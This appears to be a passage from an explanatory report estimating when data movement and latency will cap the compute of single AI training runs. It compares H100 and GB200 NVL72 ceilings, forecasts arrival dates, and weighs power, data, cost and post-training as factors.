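Models with fewer, wider layers would help in the same way as larger batches, because the limit depends on batch size and number of layers only through their ratio, b/L. In the baseline, depth grows almost as fast as batch size, so their effects nearly cancel. If models stayed at 100 layers while batches grew at the baseline rate, the paper's general formula would put the end of efficient scaling at about 5e30 FLOP rather than 2e28.

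There is very little evidence on whether holding depth constant as models grow would work. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a 151-million-parameter model to 604 million parameters, either by doubling its width or by making it four times deeper. The number of steps fell with batch size in the same way for both versions, so the deeper model did not have a larger critical batch size than the wider one. But this single comparison between small models doesn't show how much quality a model with trillions of parameters would lose if it stayed at 100 layers. Epoch AI thinks holding depth constant is less plausible than growing batches faster.

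### Sparsity and less frequent synchronization

In the paper's formula, sparsity raises the ceiling only if it lets the batch grow faster than the square root of the sparsity factor. DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence that it does. Its sparsity factor is 18, which has a square root of about 4.2, and its batch was ten times the roughly 6 million tokens that the baseline formula gives for a dense model with the same training compute. But the difference could also come from an error in the dense formula, and one model isn't enough to tell. The three teams that measured critical batch sizes all used dense models.

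Another approach is to synchronize less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, several copies of a model each train on their own data for hundreds of steps before combining their changes. Later versions spread the exchange out so that it overlaps with training. DiLoCo greatly reduces the traffic between copies, but it doesn't address the main causes of the 2e28 ceiling, which are traffic within each copy, where tensor parallelism splits the layers, and memory bandwidth inside the chips.

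DiLoCo could help indirectly by training copies of the model independently. Together, the copies process more tokens in the same number of successive steps, which has much the same effect on training time as a larger batch. The limits assume ordinary gradient descent, so they don't strictly apply to DiLoCo. It isn't yet known how many copies can train this way before the model gets worse. Epoch AI expects that such methods could use spare chips at scattered sites, but thinks they are unlikely to produce frontier models.

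### Faster links and lower latency

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated improved versions of the H100. One has a tenth of the latency, inside the chip and in the network. Another has a hypothetical "global NVLink", which connects any number of GPUs at the speed NVLink reaches within a server.

| Hardware | End of efficient scaling, dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary H100 | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
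| A tenth of the latency | 1e29 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| Global NVLink | 4e29 FLOP | 7e29 FLOP |
| Global NVLink and a tenth of the latency | 5e31 FLOP | 1e32 FLOP |
| Infinite network bandwidth and a tenth of the latency | 9e31 FLOP | 6e32 FLOP |

For dense models, lower latency alone raises the ceiling 5-fold and global NVLink alone raises it 20-fold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold. With ordinary links, the work has to be split into large pieces, and each piece takes so much longer than the latency that cutting the latency helps little. Faster links allow smaller pieces, which take less time, until latency makes up most of that time and more bandwidth no longer helps. Lower latency then lets the pieces shrink further.

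This 2,500-fold gain is more than three orders of magnitude, yet according to the paper's summary, better interconnects may add "no more than two". The two figures start from different limits. The summary's figure comes from the latency formula, in which a tenfold cut in latency raises the limit a hundredfold, and it starts from 3e30 FLOP, the limit for a cluster that already has very fast links everywhere. The simulation starts from 2e28 FLOP and includes the gain from installing those links. Three orders of magnitude is therefore the relevant figure for how far hardware could move the 2e28 ceiling.

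Both figures depend on the tenfold cut in latency, which may not happen. The cut would bring latency down to 900 nanoseconds, only several times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory. Epoch AI says latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. It thinks even a gain of one order of magnitude would be hard, because memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency would all have to improve together.

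### The ceiling for a GB200 NVL72 rack

NVIDIA has since connected many more GPUs with one set of fast links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper has no figure for the GB200 NVL72 rack, so the calculation below is new. It uses their node-level formula and treats the whole rack as a single chip.

According to the NVIDIA specifications that Epoch AI quotes, a rack performs 360 quadrillion FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. Assuming half that speed at 16 bits, it performs 9e16 MAC per second. Its memory moves 576 terabytes per second, or 1.44e14 two-byte numbers in each direction, and its external links carry 28.8 terabits per second, or 1.8e12 numbers. This gives

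- d' = 4 × 9e16 / (3 × 1.8e12) ≈ 66,700
- b' = 9e16 / 1.44e14 = 625

With the same 4 million tokens per batch, 100 layers and three months as before, the ceiling is about 1.1e29 MAC, or 2e29 FLOP, roughly ten times the ceiling for the H100. A rack does 23 times as much arithmetic as an H100 server and has 21 times the memory bandwidth, but only 9 times the external network bandwidth, so it needs larger pieces. It still finishes each one in 31 microseconds instead of 104.

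The run would train a model of 43 trillion parameters on about 150,000 racks, or 11 million GPUs. The calculation assumes that the links inside the rack never delay the GPUs. It has less room for error than the H100 calculation because 31 microseconds is closer to the 9-microsecond latency.

Training at 8-bit precision would double arithmetic speed and halve the size of each number. If every number took one byte, the ceiling would rise fourfold, to about 9e29 FLOP. But developers often accumulate gradients at 16 bits, as Epoch AI assumes in its 5e28 design. The extra memory traffic per operation then cancels the gain.

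### Longer runs and fewer tokens

A developer can also train for longer. Both limits grow with the square of the time allowed, so they are nine times higher for a nine-month run than for a three-month one. For the H100, this moves the end of efficient scaling to about 2e29 FLOP and the latency wall to about 2e32 FLOP. A factor of three comes directly from the extra time, and another factor of three comes from the larger model, which the developer can split efficiently over three times as many chips.

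Training on fewer tokens per parameter would raise the limits too. By the paper's formulas, both limits are inversely proportional to this ratio, so halving it from 20 to 10 would double them. Epoch AI doesn't consider this a plausible solution, because the model would be worse than a compute-optimal one trained with the same compute. Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which lowers the limits they face.

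The gains from better hardware and longer training runs multiply. At the same batch size and depth, a nine-month run on NVL72 racks could reach about 2e30 FLOP before utilization fell. It would need around 460,000 racks, which would draw about 90 gigawatts at Epoch AI's figure of 196 kilowatts per rack.

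## When would training runs reach the ceiling, and what would that change?

In November 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach 2e28 FLOP in "around 3 years", or late 2027. It started from a largest known run of about 5e25 FLOP and assumed growth of 4 to 5 times a year. But at those rates, the required 400-fold increase would take 3.7 to 4.3 years, so training runs would reach the ceiling between mid-2028 and early 2029 rather than in late 2027.

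The paper's figure of "three years" probably comes from rounding. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe 10^28 FLOP as two orders of magnitude above the largest run to date, and growing exactly 100-fold takes 3.2 years at their rate of 4.2x a year. They also put the latency wall about seven years away, but getting from 5e25 to 2e31 FLOP at that rate takes nine years.

### How large are the largest runs now?

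Many developers no longer publish enough to calculate their training compute directly, so Epoch AI estimates it by other means. It lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5e26 FLOP. OpenAI has probably done a larger run since.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said that training it was the company's largest run yet, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Aidan Clark, a research vice president at OpenAI, said these GPUs were used for pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, according to 吕 (2026) in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. The hardware was NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell NVL72, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's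 latest* (2026). The article gives the figure as 100,000 "server racks", but this must be a mistake, since it also quotes OpenAI's president Greg Brockman as saying 100,000 GPUs. At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed the run's length, precision or total FLOP, so any total is a guess. If the GPUs were GB200s, each could perform about 5e15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision and half that at 16 bits. Three months at 30% utilization would come to 1.2e27 FLOP at 8 bits or 6e26 at 16 bits. A two-month run at 16 bits would be 4e26, and a four-month run at 8 bits and 40% utilization would be about 2e27. A reasonable middle value is 1e27.

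The largest known training run is smaller than the trend predicts. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and at that rate there should have been a run of over 3e27 FLOP within 14 months of Grok 4. Either growth has slowed, or another developer has trained a larger model without disclosing it.

Compute growth might have slowed because developers were getting better returns from post-training, the stage after pretraining in which they refine the model, increasingly by rewarding it for solving problems. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Epoch AI expected compute growth to return to its earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long". The hardware for that is on its way, and according to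 PC Gamer, Huang said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. Under the 8-bit assumptions above, three months of training on all of them would provide nearly 5e27 FLOP.

### Arrival dates

These dates start from 1e27 FLOP in September 2026. The middle column uses the ceiling of roughly 2e29 FLOP calculated earlier for GB200 NVL72 racks.

| Growth per year | 2e28 (H100 ceiling) | 2e29 (NVL72 ceiling) | 2e31 (latency wall) |
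|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | May 2029 | mid-2031 | late 2035 |
| 4x | late 2028 | mid-2030 | late 2033 |
| 5x | mid-2028 | late 2029 | late 2032 |
| 6x | spring 2028 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

If Astra took half or twice as much compute as assumed, the dates in the 5x row would move by about five months. Errors in the ceilings matter more, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider an error of one order of magnitude possible, and that would move a ceiling's date by about 17 months at 5x growth.

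The 3x and 4x rows may be more realistic for the later dates. Part of past growth came from runs getting 1.4x longer each year, a trend likely to end around 2027. Without longer runs, 5x annual growth would fall to about 3.6x. Epoch AI notes that developers could compensate by building clusters faster or spreading runs across more clusters.

The first column gives the dates to compare with the 2024 forecast, but not much may change when they arrive. OpenAI already trains on NVL72 racks, which have a ceiling about ten times higher, so a developer reaching 2e28 FLOP in 2028 would probably not be using the hardware for which the 2e28 ceiling was estimated.

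### Does today's utilization test the model?

If data movement were already holding back large runs, utilization should be falling as clusters grow. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI has estimates, utilization rose slightly, by 1.1x a year (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2). Because the sample is small, Epoch AI left utilization out of its breakdown of what drives compute growth.

Fan and colleagues' run at NVIDIA, on a single large cluster, works out at about 1.1e15 FLOP per second for each GPU. For a GB200, that would be 42% of the peak speed at 16 bits, or 21% at 8 bits.

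Neither result is much evidence about the ceiling, because both come from clusters far too small to reach it. By the paper's formulas, efficient scaling ends at about 2.5 million H100s, or 150,000 NVL72 racks, and Astra's cluster had about 1% of that number of racks. The paper predicts healthy utilization at this size, but so would a model with a ceiling a hundred times higher. Low utilization would also be hard to interpret, because chips lose time to hardware failures and other problems that the paper leaves out.

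Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that answering their questions by experiment would take millions of GPUs. A partial test could use far fewer, because in their formulas the largest efficient cluster grows in proportion to the size of the model. A model with the size, depth and batch of Falcon-180B should start losing utilization at about 46,000 H100s. A developer with 100,000 H100s could train such a model on all of them and see whether utilization falls as predicted. This would test the bandwidth calculations, but not the assumptions about how batch size and depth grow.

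### Power, chips, data and money

In an August 2024 report, Epoch AI considered power, chips, data and latency together and judged a run of 2e29 FLOP feasible by 2030. That is ten times the H100 ceiling, but the two estimates are consistent because Epoch AI allowed for runs of up to nine months, which would raise the H100 ceiling to the same figure.

No single site today can perform 2e28 FLOP in three months. Doing so at 8-bit precision and 30% utilization would take about 1.7 million GB200s, drawing around 4.6 gigawatts. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's summary, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s.

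In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, so three months at full capacity would come to about 1.4e28 FLOP. Lee's calculation assumes 16-bit precision, and training at 8 bits could nearly double the total. Power and chips therefore look unlikely to keep a determined developer below 2e28 FLOP for long after 2027.

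A shortage of training data may be a bigger problem. Under the Chinchilla rule, a dense run of 2e28 FLOP needs about 260 trillion tokens, 74 times as many as Falcon-180B used, and a run of 2e29 FLOP needs over 800 trillion. Epoch AI warned in its article on GPT-5 that shortages of high-quality data might hold back compute growth more than it anticipated. A developer short of data could train a larger model on fewer tokens per parameter. This would also raise the data-movement ceiling, but it would reduce performance somewhat.

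Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote a September 2024 rental price of about $3.50 per hour for an H100. At that price and full utilization, a 2e28 FLOP run would cost about $20 billion, and a 1e30 FLOP run about $1 trillion. Real runs use less than half of the chips' peak speed, so they would cost at least twice as much. But Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices per FLOP fell in step, a 2e28 FLOP run in mid-2028 would cost about $11 billion at 40% utilization.

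The leading developers could soon afford this. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing 4x a year. A $1 trillion run would become plausible only if most of that growth continued. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph similarly say that with better links between chips, runs might reach 1e30 FLOP at good utilization, and by then money could be a tighter limit than data movement.

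### What happens past the cliff?

Past the utilization cliff, adding GPUs still increases throughput, but less than proportionally. Under the paper's cube-root and fourth-root rules for the decline in utilization, a developer needs 22 to 32 times as many GPUs to get ten times the throughput on the same model.

A larger run does better than this because its model has larger matrices, which can be split across more chips before the pieces become too small. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with ten times the compute trains a model 3.2 times larger, which raises the size of the largest efficient cluster by the same factor. Allowing for this, a three-month run with ten times the compute of one at the cliff needs about 15 to 18 times as many GPUs, so each useful FLOP takes 50% to 80% more GPU time.

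That is a modest penalty. One to one and a half years of progress in chip performance per dollar, at 49% a year, would make up for it, provided bandwidth improved as fast as arithmetic. A developer could also avoid most of the penalty by training for longer. The cliff is therefore more likely to slow the growth of the largest runs than to stop it.

The penalty gets much worse once latency becomes the bottleneck, at around 3e30 FLOP in the baseline. Extra chips then add nothing to throughput, so doubling the cluster halves utilization.

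### Pretraining is only part of the compute

Both limits apply to a single training run, in which every gradient step depends on the last. Much of what developers do with their chips has no such constraint. The Epoch AI article on GPT-5 estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, including experiments. It also estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than the $500 million spent on training Grok 4. The final training run for even a very large model was therefore a small share of research and development compute spending.

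Experiments can run in parallel, and so can inference (running a finished model for users). A developer can put a copy of the model on each group of chips large enough to hold it, and the copies don't have to exchange data. Separate copies can also generate synthetic data, which is text that one model produces for training another.

Reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards a model for solving problems, falls in between. The model makes many attempts at each problem, called rollouts, and the developer updates its weights based on the scores. Separate copies of the model can produce rollouts independently, so this work spreads easily over many chips and even many sites. The updates still happen in sequence. If each one had to wait for rollouts lasting an hour, only about 2,200 would fit in three months, however many chips the developer had. Using rollouts from weights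 a few updates old relaxes this limit. More chips mainly allow more attempts per update, and whether that keeps helping is similar to the question of how far batch sizes can grow in pretraining.

A limit on pretraining also doesn't directly limit what models can do. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, although OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though it says the figure varies by benchmark.

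Gains like this took little compute because post-training used only about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining in most models before late 2024. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, and argued in September 2025 that growth this fast couldn't last much more than a year. After that, tripling post-training would take nearly as much extra compute as tripling the whole training budget. Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6, and Astra confirmed this. Pretraining limits could therefore still slow progress, even if developers have other ways to use their chips.

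### Data movement in forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress often extrapolate training compute. Epoch AI's August 2024 report includes a data-movement limit, the latency wall. But a later Epoch AI projection of how many models will exceed given compute thresholds up to 2030 does not use data movement in its alternative scenarios. It bases them on investment in the largest run, the number of models released each year, and how many of those models come close to the largest run.

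Leaving out the data movement limit probably makes little difference to a projection that ends in 2030. At 5x growth from Astra, the largest run would reach about 1e30 FLOP by the end of that year, five times the NVL72 ceiling. Under the scaling rules above, the same number of chips would deliver about 7e29 to 8e29 FLOP, a loss that a few months of growth would make up. The problem is bigger for forecasts that continue the 5x trend beyond late 2032 with three-month runs, because they assume training runs that, on the paper's baseline, no number of chips could finish in three months.
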